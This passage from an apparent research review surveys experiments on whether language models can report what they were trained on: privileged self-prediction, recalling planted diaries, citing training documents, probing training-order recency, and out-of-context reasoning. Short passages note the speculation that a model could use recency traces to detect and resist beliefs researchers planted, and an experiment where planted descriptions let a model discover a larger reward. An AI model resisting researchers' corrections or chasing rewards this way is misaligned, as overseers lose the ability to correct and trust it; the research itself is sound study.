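The models did about as well with this false description as with the true one. The team measured accuracy as the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers, which equals (1 + *H* − *F*)/2. With the document about introspection, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one. Qwen2.5-72B reached 96.6% under the false description when the prompt included a poetic text about attention. Anyone who believed that description would have concluded that the model could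 detect its fine-tuning almost perfectly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that the model cannot determine what kind of intervention took place.

In a preliminary experiment, the team processed the opening exchange with a version of the model that fine-tuning had made broadly misbehave, then switched back to the original for the question. On average, this raised the probability of a yes by 0.8 percentage points on questions about the intervention, but by 11.9 points on debatable questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the team did not count the result as detection. The comparison is limited because broad misbehavior is a different target from a single concept, but nothing here suggests that the models were sensitive to fine-tuning as such.

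Text in the prompt can cause a similar mistake. Singh and colleagues told models that they were obsessed with some concept, without changing their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported that someone had injected a thought. That answer might be reasonable when the only other option is that nothing happened, so the team added a third option, manipulation through the text. The models still did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

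Researchers can use both manipulations in a planted-document experiment. They steer the original model toward Quellmouth, or fill its prompt with talk of Quellmouth, and ask it the same question about fine-tuning. If it answers yes as often as the model that trained on the article, a yes shows only that Quellmouth is prominent. Slocum and colleagues saw signs of this prominence in their models, which tended to bring up the planted topic whatever the question.

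### A second model with the same evidence

The last control concerns privileged access, a model's ability to report something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced its present form in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked models about their behavior in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model were relying only on those examples, the second should predict the first model's behavior equally well.

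On tasks kept out of training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples did not close the first gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

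Binder and colleagues then changed the behavior of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behavior in the training data. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. This is tracking as defined above, although the reports concerned the model's behavior, not the contents of its training.

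The advantage was limited. The models could not beat a guess of the most common answer when the property depended on a long reply, such as the sentiment of a movie review. GPT-4o also predicted whether Llama would give in to a user's hint or challenge slightly better than Llama did (76.5% to 74.5%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally compute its reply and then determine the property from it, which would be hard to do for a whole review. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access but point out that it does not require the model to monitor its own states.

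The main criticism of Binder and colleagues' comparison is that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that similar models should predict each other well, and that every model is most similar to itself. They compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. For each pair of sentences or words, they measured which one a model gave the higher probability and also asked it which was better. A model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. This means that a fair test needs a second model nearly identical to the first. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models also did poorly before fine-tuning.

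Later results vary by task. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 matched examples of how edits to a prompt changed one model's behavior, and neither model had an advantage in predicting its own behavior. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used the same two models and found such an advantage for three kinds of explanation. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their more varied task may need more training data before the effect appears.

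Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a control that requires no second round of training. They showed 12 models the exact items from nine behavioral tests and asked each model how it would behave. The predictions correlated with actual behavior at 0.24. When they asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28, so asking a model about itself gave no more accurate predictions. They also found that training a model to predict its own behavior changes that behavior. Binder and colleagues allowed for this by training the second model on how the first behaved after its self-prediction training. Reports of training contents avoid this problem, because further training can't change whether an article was in an earlier training set.

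Planted documents also make it easy to produce the nearly identical second model that Song and colleagues ask for, because the two models in the swapped design start from the same weights and are trained in the same way. A researcher could show the second model a collection of the first model's ordinary answers, such as its estimates of ambulance journeys, and ask which documents the first model was trained on. If the second model identified them as well as the first did, the first model's reports could still reflect its training, but they would not be evidence of privileged access.

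## Recalling planted documents and naming their source

A model that correctly reports one planted article may still leave out others on the same subject. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether models can recall every relevant document and then stop.

### Reciting a whole diary

Prato and colleagues invented thousands of diarists and gave each one to eight diary entries. Each entry was a separate training document with a title, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 3", and one to eight randomly chosen lines, such as "Weather: Rain" or "Mood: Happy". The test was a single request, "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order." An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no extra entries and no mistakes.

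The team trained the models on all the entries and, for 90% of the diarists, on the recall request and its correct answer. It split the remaining diarists evenly between validation and the final test, so the training data contained the test diarists' entries only as separate documents. At first the team trained the models on the entries and then on the requests, but the models forgot the entries, so the team mixed the two. The datasets ranged from 1,000 diarists with 4,482 entries to 64,000 diarists with 288,000 entries.

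The team tested three families of models, all tiny by current standards: OPT (7 million to 2.7 billion weights), Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion) and Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion). OPT and Pythia simply continue a text from left to right, while Flan-T5 has one component that reads the input and another that writes the output. With 32,000 diarists, three of the smaller models answered the following shares of test requests correctly, starting either from their existing weights or from random ones:

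| Model | Existing weights | Random weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| OPT, 125 million | 91.94% | 82.19% |
| Pythia, 70 million | 21.56% | 45.50% |
| Flan-T5 Small, 77 million | 13.12% | 12.06% |

Larger models generally did better, as did models trained on more diarists, but the pattern varied by family. The smallest OPT model improved up to 4,000 diarists and then got worse, probably because it ran out of capacity. The 125-million-weight OPT model was still improving at 64,000, and on the largest datasets it did far better than a 160-million-weight Pythia model. That Pythia model did better when trained from random weights than from its pretrained ones, so its design alone can't explain its poor result. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million weights, and only on the two largest datasets.

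The models that failed mostly did so by not stopping after the right number of entries. With 8,000 diarists, the small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while the larger ones usually recalled the right number. Flan-T5 models of every size also stopped seemingly at random on that dataset, but with 32,000 diarists the larger ones learned to stop correctly. Accuracy did not fall as the number of entries rose to eight, and longer entries did not contain more errors.

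It is easy to work out how a model would score if it knew the entries but not where to stop. Suppose it recites them perfectly and stops after *K* entries, where *K* is between one and eight and has nothing to do with the diarist. Each diary length is equally common in the test, so the expected score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{8} P(K=k)\cdot\frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{8} = 12.5\%.$$

Both of Flan-T5 Small's scores are within a percentage point of this. The model may have memorized the entries quite well but learned nothing about the length of each diary.

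Prato and colleagues also trained models on the same diaries with each person's entries merged into one document. Every model did better, and Flan-T5 was nearly perfect at all sizes. A merged diary ends after its last entry, so a model can memorize where to stop along with the text, whereas no document marks the end of the diary when the entries are separate.

### Whether the models know how much they know

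Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about a diarist. Their results give this some support. The number of entries was random, so a model couldn't infer it from a name, and a model that gets 92% of diaries exactly right must be drawing on the entries themselves. The recall requests in the training data concerned other diarists, so they don't undermine this. But they gave the models up to 57,600 worked examples of complete recall, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would do this without being taught.

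However, a model could stop in the right place without being able to state the total. While training on the entries, OPT and Pythia had to predict the number after "Tom's Diary Entry". If Tom wrote five entries, each number from 1 to 5 follows those words equally often and 6 never does. A model that has learned this can recite the entries in order and stop when the next number is improbable. It might still be unable to answer "How many entries did Tom write?", a question the experiment did not include.

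This might also explain why Flan-T5 did so badly with separate entries. Prato and colleagues suggest its architecture or the training settings were responsible, but they also gave Flan-T5 each entry's title as input, including the number, so training on the entries never required it to predict which numbers went with which name. The larger Flan-T5 models did learn to stop when they had enough diarists to learn from, so there must be another way to learn it.

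The team's further tests on OPT and Pythia also suggest that the models go from one entry to the next without keeping count. When the researchers started an answer with the second entry, the models continued with the third and fourth. When they started it with the last entry followed by the first, the models continued with the second and third but eventually skipped some entries, including the last, which was already in the answer. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found a mechanism that could produce such omissions. When a model lists several answers to a question, such as the cities of a country, it internally promotes all of them and suppresses those it has already given. A model working this way could end its list when it has no answers left to promote, without counting them.

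Every diarist in the test had at least one entry, so "none" was never the right answer, and a model that invents a diary for any unfamiliar name would lose no points for doing so. The experiment therefore measures how completely models recall planted documents, but not their false-alarm rate for people who were not in training.

The diary answers reach *statement*, one of the four levels of report. The request already mentions diary entries, and the model reproduces their text but does not report that it was in the training data.

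Complete recall is much less common outside such drills. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts that can have more than one recorded answer. Complete recall averaged 5.48% for open models with fewer than 10 billion weights and reached 52.38% for the best open model with more than a trillion. Larger models also gave more partial answers, so a model that recalls something about a subject may well be leaving something out.

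### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

A model can recite a diary entry's title along with its text because the title is part of the entry, but most facts in a training corpus have no such label next to them. Khalifa and colleagues added a label to each document and then trained a model to cite it.

They generated 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, such as where one studied and where another worked. Each fact appeared in only one document, so every question had exactly one correct source. Each document's identifier consisted of the first three letters of its subjects' surnames in random order, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

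The team trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents with their identifiers. In a second stage, it trained the model on questions followed by an answer and a citation. For a question *z*, an answer *r* and an identifier *c*, this stage raises

$$\log P(r \mid z) + \log P(c \mid z, r),$$

so the model learns to answer first and then to name a document that supports the answer. The second stage covered only half of the documents. The test questions came from the other half, for which the model had seen identifiers in the documents but had never practiced citing them.

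The model's ability to cite sources depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model answered questions but mostly failed to cite the right source. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those, or about 42% of all the questions. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative with fewer drawbacks was to put the identifier only at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also produced correct citations, presumably because the recitation recreated the text that had come before the identifier in training.

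The model might have guessed the identifiers from surnames, since a question about Lora Johnston suggests an identifier containing "joh". To test this, Khalifa and colleagues took 352,000 pairs of questions about people with the same surname and compared the model's ten most likely identifiers for each question in a pair. The average overlap was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a more convincing check, they replaced the identifiers with random eight-digit numbers. The model then cited the right document for 39.8% of the questions it answered correctly. It could output only identifiers that existed, but picking one of those at random would succeed about once in 100,000 tries.

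The model also cited documents poorly unless Khalifa and colleagues added copies of each one with the sentences in a different order. Repeating the same facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations. When an identifier appears after every sentence, the model has to recall it only the first time and can then copy it from earlier in the text. Reordering likely helps because it puts a different sentence first in each copy, so the model must link the identifier to more of the document's facts. Even so, documents with more facts were harder to cite.

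These citations reach the level of *identification*, and the random numbers make them hard to explain as guesses. But the model learned the identifier as text that goes with a fact, much as it learned a person's birthday, so it need not retain any trace of the training step that used the document. The test also required a citation every time, so it could not measure how often the model would cite a document for something it had not been trained on.

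### Citations from less regular documents

The invented biographies were short and all written to the same templates. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents called RepliQA, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to each passage hardly worked. With Qwen-2.5-7B, only 2.4% of the citations for RepliQA questions were correct, compared with 0.9% for a model that had learned the citation format but had not trained on the documents. Putting the title after each fact, which had worked for the biographies, raised the share of correct citations only to 2.5%.

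Huang and colleagues then had language models write new training examples from the documents. Some examples named a title and asked about the document's content. Others asked questions that drew on several documents and gave answers with citations. This raised the share of correct RepliQA citations to 24.4%, but it added about seven times as much text as the original corpus. Unlike in the biography experiment, the model had practiced citing the test documents, because the new examples covered them.

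In experiments with RepliQA alone, repeating the documents more often helped less than training on the new examples. With extra repetition, the model's success at naming a title from the full document rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its success when given only a question and its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. The model trained on the new examples scored 95.2% and 54.2% on these two tests. Both models did better with the full document, so recognizing a whole document is evidently much easier than remembering where a single fact came from.

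Titles are easier to guess than random numbers, so Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely their meaning matched each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. Where the titles were least helpful, about 40% of the model's citations were still correct, compared with 55.9% where they were most helpful. Citation scores can be misleading without such a check. Wikipedia titles are often just the name of the thing in question, and on one Wikipedia task a model with no training on the labeled documents got 20.0% of its citations right, compared with 24.1% after training with titles attached.

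General ability did not make up for the missing training. When prompted with three examples, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1 because the researchers could restrict only their own models to titles in the corpus.

### Tracing an answer from outside

An investigator who has the training documents can look for the source of an answer without asking the model. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests this with a new benchmark, FakeWiki, which contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places, events and concepts. The researchers trained nine open models on the articles and on rewritten versions of them, then asked five short questions about each article. A tracing method received the model's answer, and in most cases the question, and ranked the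 documents by how likely they were to support the answer. It succeeded if the right article, or a rewritten version that kept the relevant facts, appeared in the top ten.

A search for similar wording can do well on this task without finding text that supports the answer. To prevent that, Li and colleagues included "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. They also disguised some questions. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, for three approaches: the best of eleven text-search methods, a combination of text search with the model's activations, and a ranker trained on answers about other articles.

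| Form of the question | Text search | With activations | Trained ranker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Content words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The ranker learned partly from anti-documents, which taught it to distinguish documents that support an answer from those that only resemble it. It beat the best text search for 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type, but it found the source of fewer than one in five answers to indirect questions.

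These rates are not comparable with the citation results above, because including the right document in a list of ten is much easier than naming it in a single citation. They also measure something different, since in this experiment the model only states the planted fact and the investigator identifies the article. A ranking can match an answer to an article even if the model never trained on that article, for example if the answer is a lucky guess. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer. The models had trained on several versions of each article, so leaving out one version might not have changed the answer.

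Huang and colleagues compared a model's citations from memory with citations it chose from five documents retrieved by a search of the corpus. The citations from memory were better than those based on a poor search but worse than those based on a good one. Citing from memory can therefore be useful when no good search is available, but these results give no reason to think the model knows anything about its sources that a person with the corpus could not find out.

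### Whether an answer came from the prompt or from training

A model trained to cite always names a training document, so it never has to determine whether its answer came from training at all. Afendulev and colleagues examined a simple version of that decision in four models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and labeled the source of its answer as "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (its own). Asked for the capital of France, a model would answer "Tokyo" and report context if the document gave Tokyo as the capital, but answer "Paris" and report knowledge if the document was about snow.

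Afendulev and colleagues tested how a model arrives at this report. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. The researchers edited this cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source. Deleting the document's part of the cache, or replacing it with that of another document, never changed the report, even though the model could quote the replacement. They then replaced the question and answer's part with the same part from another run, which had an identically worded question and answer but a different document. Every report changed to match the other run. The report therefore depends on information the model stores while answering, rather than on rereading the document afterwards.

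This is evidence about *attribution*, since the models' claims about where an answer came from depend on how they produced it. It doesn't establish how accurate such claims are in general, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model's answer and its report were both as expected (at least 92% of runs in most conditions). They also leave open whether the trace records that the model *used* the document or only that a relevant document was available. For example, if the document gives the capital as Paris, the expected report is "context", even though the model already knew the answer.

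The experiment involved no planted training data, and its two labels are too coarse to identify such data. A model would be expected to answer "Knowledge" whether it learned a fact in pretraining or from fine-tuning on planted documents, and a model that had guessed well would have no better label to choose.

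## Reporting when something was learned

A model that can only label its answers "context" or "knowledge" might still be able to distinguish what it learned early in training from what it learned late. Fine-tuning always comes after pretraining, so a model with this ability could pick out planted facts without retaining anything about the documents they came from. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this in *Fresh in Memory* by teaching models about thousands of renamed people in a known order.

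### Six stages of training on renamed people

The researchers took 16,000 famous people from a historical database and gave each one a random alias, so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them from pretraining. The aliases were meaningless strings such as "sjdhf" in one version of the data and phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" in the other, which also had much more varied wording in its examples. The model trained on four facts about each person, such as when sjdhf was born and which region sjdhf lived in.

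The researchers divided the people into six groups of more than 2,600 each. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on one group at a time, with five passes through each group's examples. They then asked about every alias in words that the training data had never used, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the model's activations. For each stage *j*, they averaged the activations over the set of people *E*ⱼ in that stage:

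$$c_j = \frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{e \in E_j} h(e),$$

where *h*(*e*) is the list of numbers at one layer and one token of the question about person *e*. To compare the six averages, they drew an axis in the direction *c*₁ − *c*₆ and measured where each average fell along it.

The averages fell in the order of training, roughly on a straight line. Drawing the axis between the first and last stages guarantees that those two will be far apart, but not that the four in between will be in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also computed the axis from only two of their four training runs, and the averages from the other two still fell in order along it. An axis drawn between the fifth and sixth stages also put the averages in order, although axes between neighboring early stages misplaced a few.

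Each run used new aliases, but the lines from different runs were roughly parallel. The researchers suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, since fine-tuning would probably have created a different one each time.

### Determining the stage of a single alias

Orderly averages don't show that anyone could determine the stage of one particular alias. The activations for individual people vary enormously, and the plane that best separates the six averages captures only about 1% of that variation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. For two stages, a probe computes

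$$P(\text{later stage} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training the probe sets the direction *w* and the offset *b*. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the aliases from the two stages and tested it on the other 20%. The language model had trained on all of these aliases, but the probe had never processed the ones in its test, so it could not succeed by memorizing which alias belonged to which stage.

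Probes distinguished first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They were less accurate for stages closer together, and less accurate for the first and second stages than for the fifth and sixth. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers used the model from before fine-tuning, when they mixed all six groups together from the start, and when they shuffled the probe's labels.

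These controls matter because a probe can succeed by detecting differences between texts that have nothing to do with training. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which used probes to detect memorized text, found that they could separate two sets of texts on such differences alone, with accuracy reaching roughly 70% for GPT-2 Medium and 80% for Mistral-7B. The random aliases in *Fresh in Memory* seem to have removed this problem.

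The team also found the effect in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Probes reached about 85% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B with a LoRA adapter. A single pass through five times as many distinct examples gave the same probe accuracy as the usual five passes, so repeated exposure to the same text wasn't necessary.

### Teaching the model to name the stage

A probe's success shows what an investigator can find in the activations, which may be more than the model can report. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. Models can fail to use available information even when answering ordinary multiple-choice questions. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), one probe recovered the correct answer from a model's activations and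 another recovered the answer the model was about to give, and the two answers often differed.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model could report the training stage in words. They fine-tuned it on two groups of 8,000 people, one after the other, then trained it further on the question "Which training stage is this alias from?", with "A" as the answer for the first group and "B" for the second. This training covered 80% of the aliases. On the remaining 20%, the model gave the right stage 79.8% of the time.

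This is strong evidence that the reports depended on training. There were 3,200 held-out aliases, so a model that guessed would rarely score more than two percentage points away from 50%. These aliases were random, so they gave no hint of the stage, and the extra training never included their answers. The extra training could therefore only have taught the model to express information left by the first two rounds. If the model made errors equally often on both groups, its *d*-prime would be about 1.67, compared with 0.29 for the invented model that said yes to 150 planted documents and 130 withheld ones.

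The probes still did better than the model's own reports. *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, an earlier workshop version of the work, gives 90% for probes and 80% for reports in the two-stage design. An investigator with access to the activations would therefore do better to use a probe than to ask the model.

Naming a training stage is a form of *identification*, the most demanding level of report, but this was an easy version because the model chose between only two answers, one of which was always right. The test included no aliases from outside the training data and no "neither" option, so it could not measure how often the model would assign a stage to an alias it had never trained on.

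It is also unclear what the model learned to report. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The predictions tracked the models' accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated a model's answers were on one option. A model trained to name stages might similarly be reporting how familiar an alias is, which would give the right answer as long as the later group was the more familiar one. The held-out aliases came from the same two groups as the others, so the test could not show whether the model was reporting the stage or the alias's familiarity.

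Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not show that a model can name the stage without this extra training. Introspection adapters also depend on extra training, though they describe behaviors instead of stages.

### Recent names and remembered examples

In all these tests, the model could succeed by associating a *name* with a stage, without remembering any of the training examples that contained the name. To test for memory of particular examples, the researchers put every person in both stages but used different questions in each. In the first stage, the model might learn when sjdhf was born, and in the second, what sjdhf did for a living. The alias alone no longer indicated a stage, so the probe had to determine which stage had contained a given question about a given person.

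Its accuracy was only about 60%, even though this test used the exact questions from training. Traces of the names also survived further training better than traces of the examples. After the sequential stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the models for 30 more passes on shuffled data from all the stages. Probes could still distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names with about 63% accuracy, down from over 90%. With the more natural data, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. The signal for individual questions vanished.

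A person may likewise know that they only recently started hearing a name without remembering any conversation in which it came up. A model's treating Quellmouth as a recent name is therefore not evidence that it remembers the *Courier* article. Suppose the researcher trains it on the article first and on the guidebook entry a week later. The model might correctly report that it learned about Quellmouth recently but be unable to report which text came first.

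### Recency, repetition and mixed training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the direction they found "training-order recency". To test whether it reflects when the model first trained on a name or when it last did, they took a model that had completed all six stages and trained it again on one of the earlier groups. That group's average moved to the most recent end of the line, which rules out first exposure. Retraining also affected groups that were not retrained. Retraining on the second group, for example, reversed the order of some of the later groups.

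Training one stage for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average further toward the recent end. The six groups stayed in the correct order, but the researchers expect that a stage with 30 passes would look more recent than a following stage with only three. A model that used this direction to answer questions about timing could therefore wrongly report that it had read about a town recently because it had read about it often.

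The mixed training is harder to explain. After 30 passes through shuffled data, the model had trained on all six groups equally recently, so if the direction measured only recency, the original order should have disappeared. The groups' averages moved closer together but stayed in order. The researchers suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task. They also considered whether the direction reflects the average time since *all* of a name's exposures. That fits the surviving order better, but probe accuracy should then have kept falling, and it stayed mostly flat after the first few passes.

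### The link to recognizing a name

The researchers also examined the model between stages, when it had trained on only some of the groups. The groups it had not yet seen lay at one end of the line and the newest group at the other, with groups seen earlier in between. By the end of the fourth stage, the first group had moved back among the unseen ones. A different axis, drawn from the unseen groups to the first group, separated the two and still put the stages in the right order.

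This connects the result to earlier work on how models recognize names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active on names familiar to the model and inactive on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. The best ones worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs alike. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and its counterpart was active on the unfamiliar name "Michael Joordan".

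They then changed the strength of these features to see whether this affected the model's answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and also refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent athlete called Wilson Brown. This is evidence that models use name recognition to determine whether to answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no such evidence for training order and say they cannot claim that models ordinarily use it.

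A model may also have trained on a name without being able to recall facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. A town that appeared only in one article the model can't recall would probably count as unknown, and a model that relied on this feature would wrongly report that it hadn't trained on the article.

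### Whether confidence explains the signal

The probes might be detecting confidence, since models may be more confident about names they trained on recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with 13 statistics. Six described the activations, such as their overall size, and seven described the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, such as how evenly it spread them. For each set of statistics, they sorted the examples into bins with similar values on every statistic in the set. They discarded examples until each bin held equal numbers from both stages, and trained new probes on the remaining examples.

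With these statistics balanced, the new probes did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size at eight of the last ten token positions. If the probes had relied on the statistics, their accuracy should have dropped close to 50%. The researchers also had the model continue each question 20 times and measured how uncertain and varied the continuations were. Balancing these measures lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so confidence probably accounts for part of the signal but not most of it.

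The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* proposes a related explanation. In most layers in the second half of Llama-3.2-1B, a linear function of the activations explained over 60% of the variation in the score the model had given to the token it had just read. If a model predicts recently learned material better, a probe for training order might instead be measuring how well the model predicted the alias.

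In one balancing test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the probabilities the model had given to earlier tokens, along with related measures, and probe accuracy hardly changed at most positions. This makes the simplest version of the familiarity explanation unlikely. However, they balanced each set of statistics separately, so a combination could explain more than any one set does. Familiarity might also take a form that none of their statistics captured.

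### Order in pretraining, and calendar dates

The renamed people came in separate blocks, while developers usually shuffle pretraining data. Even so, pretraining leaves traces of its order. A plot in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) shows the loss on a text inserted once into the continued pretraining of OLMo-2 7B. The loss fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. If later texts have had less time to fade, a finished model should on average give them slightly higher probabilities.

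Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found this pattern in the open model families Pythia and OLMo. They correlated the probability each model gave to its training passages with the order in which it processed them, using up to a million passages at a time. The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but with so many passages the researchers could be confident they were real. Their test also suggested that the developers of one Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation. As in the experiment with renamed people, traces of the original order survived later training on reshuffled data.

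A correlation of 0.1 means that order accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the passages rank, which is far too little to date any one of them. How well a model retains a text also depends on more than the time since training. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) found that retention varies over the course of training in a way that is predictable from the optimizer settings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, constant, so their clean ordering may not appear in training runs that vary it.

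Training order differs from calendar time, since a model trained on shuffled data may process a news story from 2022 before one from 2012. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models about 18 facts that change over time, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. No model's answers consistently implied the same year. A model might therefore contain a usable trace of when it trained on the *Courier* article but still be unable to say reliably what year it is.

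Krasheninnikov and colleagues speculate that a model could use training order to detect, and perhaps resist, beliefs that researchers had recently planted in it. Recency is a more immediate problem for experiments on training-content reports, because planted names are recent and withheld names are entirely new, so a model could tell them apart without remembering any document. To rule this out, a researcher could fine-tune the model on a news article about Quellmouth and a guidebook entry about Dunmarrow in the same stage, then ask which town the news article was about. Both names would be equally recent, so the model could not answer from recency alone.

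## Stating facts that the training documents only imply

Suppose the *Courier* article dates the bridge collapse to 1974, the council minutes show that Ada Finch was mayor of Quellmouth from 1970 to 1978, and no document mentions both facts. If a researcher asks the fine-tuned model who was mayor when the bridge fell, the correct answer is "Ada Finch", but a search of the training data will not find a document that says so.

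A model that states a fact its training documents only imply is doing out-of-context reasoning: it uses those documents to answer a question when none of them is in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, adds that the conclusion must require non-trivial reasoning and that the steps must not appear in the text the model is processing. The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer, and some of it may also happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict its data.

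### Descriptions of invented chatbots

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) were the first to define the term, in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots with one task each. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on 300 copies of each one-sentence description. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, naming the chatbot in each prompt. A reply as Pangolin counted as correct only if it was in German, although the training data contained no German replies and the prompt didn't mention German.

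The fine-tuned model failed to state facts that the training documents only implied. It was right at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

The team then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none demonstrated the task. Training on these paraphrases instead of the identical copies raised accuracy to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing their own tasks helped only when combined with the paraphrases. With both, and one particular prompt wording, accuracy rose with model size across four GPT-3 models, from 10% to 14%, 29% and 37%. Part of this trend reflects general ability, since the smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

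Results varied widely between tasks around this average. With the same wording, the largest model always produced Quokka's sentence and gave the right calling code about 60% of the time, but it never answered in German, which is the paper's best-known example. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in new words, so they could state what Pangolin does but could not do it themselves. This is the reverse of the ambulance example, in which the planted article affects an answer that never mentions the article.

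A harder version of the test replaced the chatbot's name in the prompt with a phrase such as "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents linked the invented company Latent to Pangolin, and another linked Pangolin to German. The best model scored only 9%. But with one prompt wording, GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test questions. The prompt shared no keywords with the documents about German, so Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this result.

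They also fine-tuned one LLaMA-7B model on all the chatbot descriptions and another on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. Removing these changed less than 10% of the data. Both models then went through reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. The prompt named Pangolin and asked in English for a movie review. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10. After 500 updates, the first model was replying in German 88% of the time, while the second never discovered the larger reward. The Pangolin descriptions caused this difference, but the 88% doesn't show how often they alone would have produced German, because the reward kept strengthening German replies once they appeared.

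### Two sources that disagree

Models can also infer which sources to follow. Berglund and colleagues wrote conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots and attributed them to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

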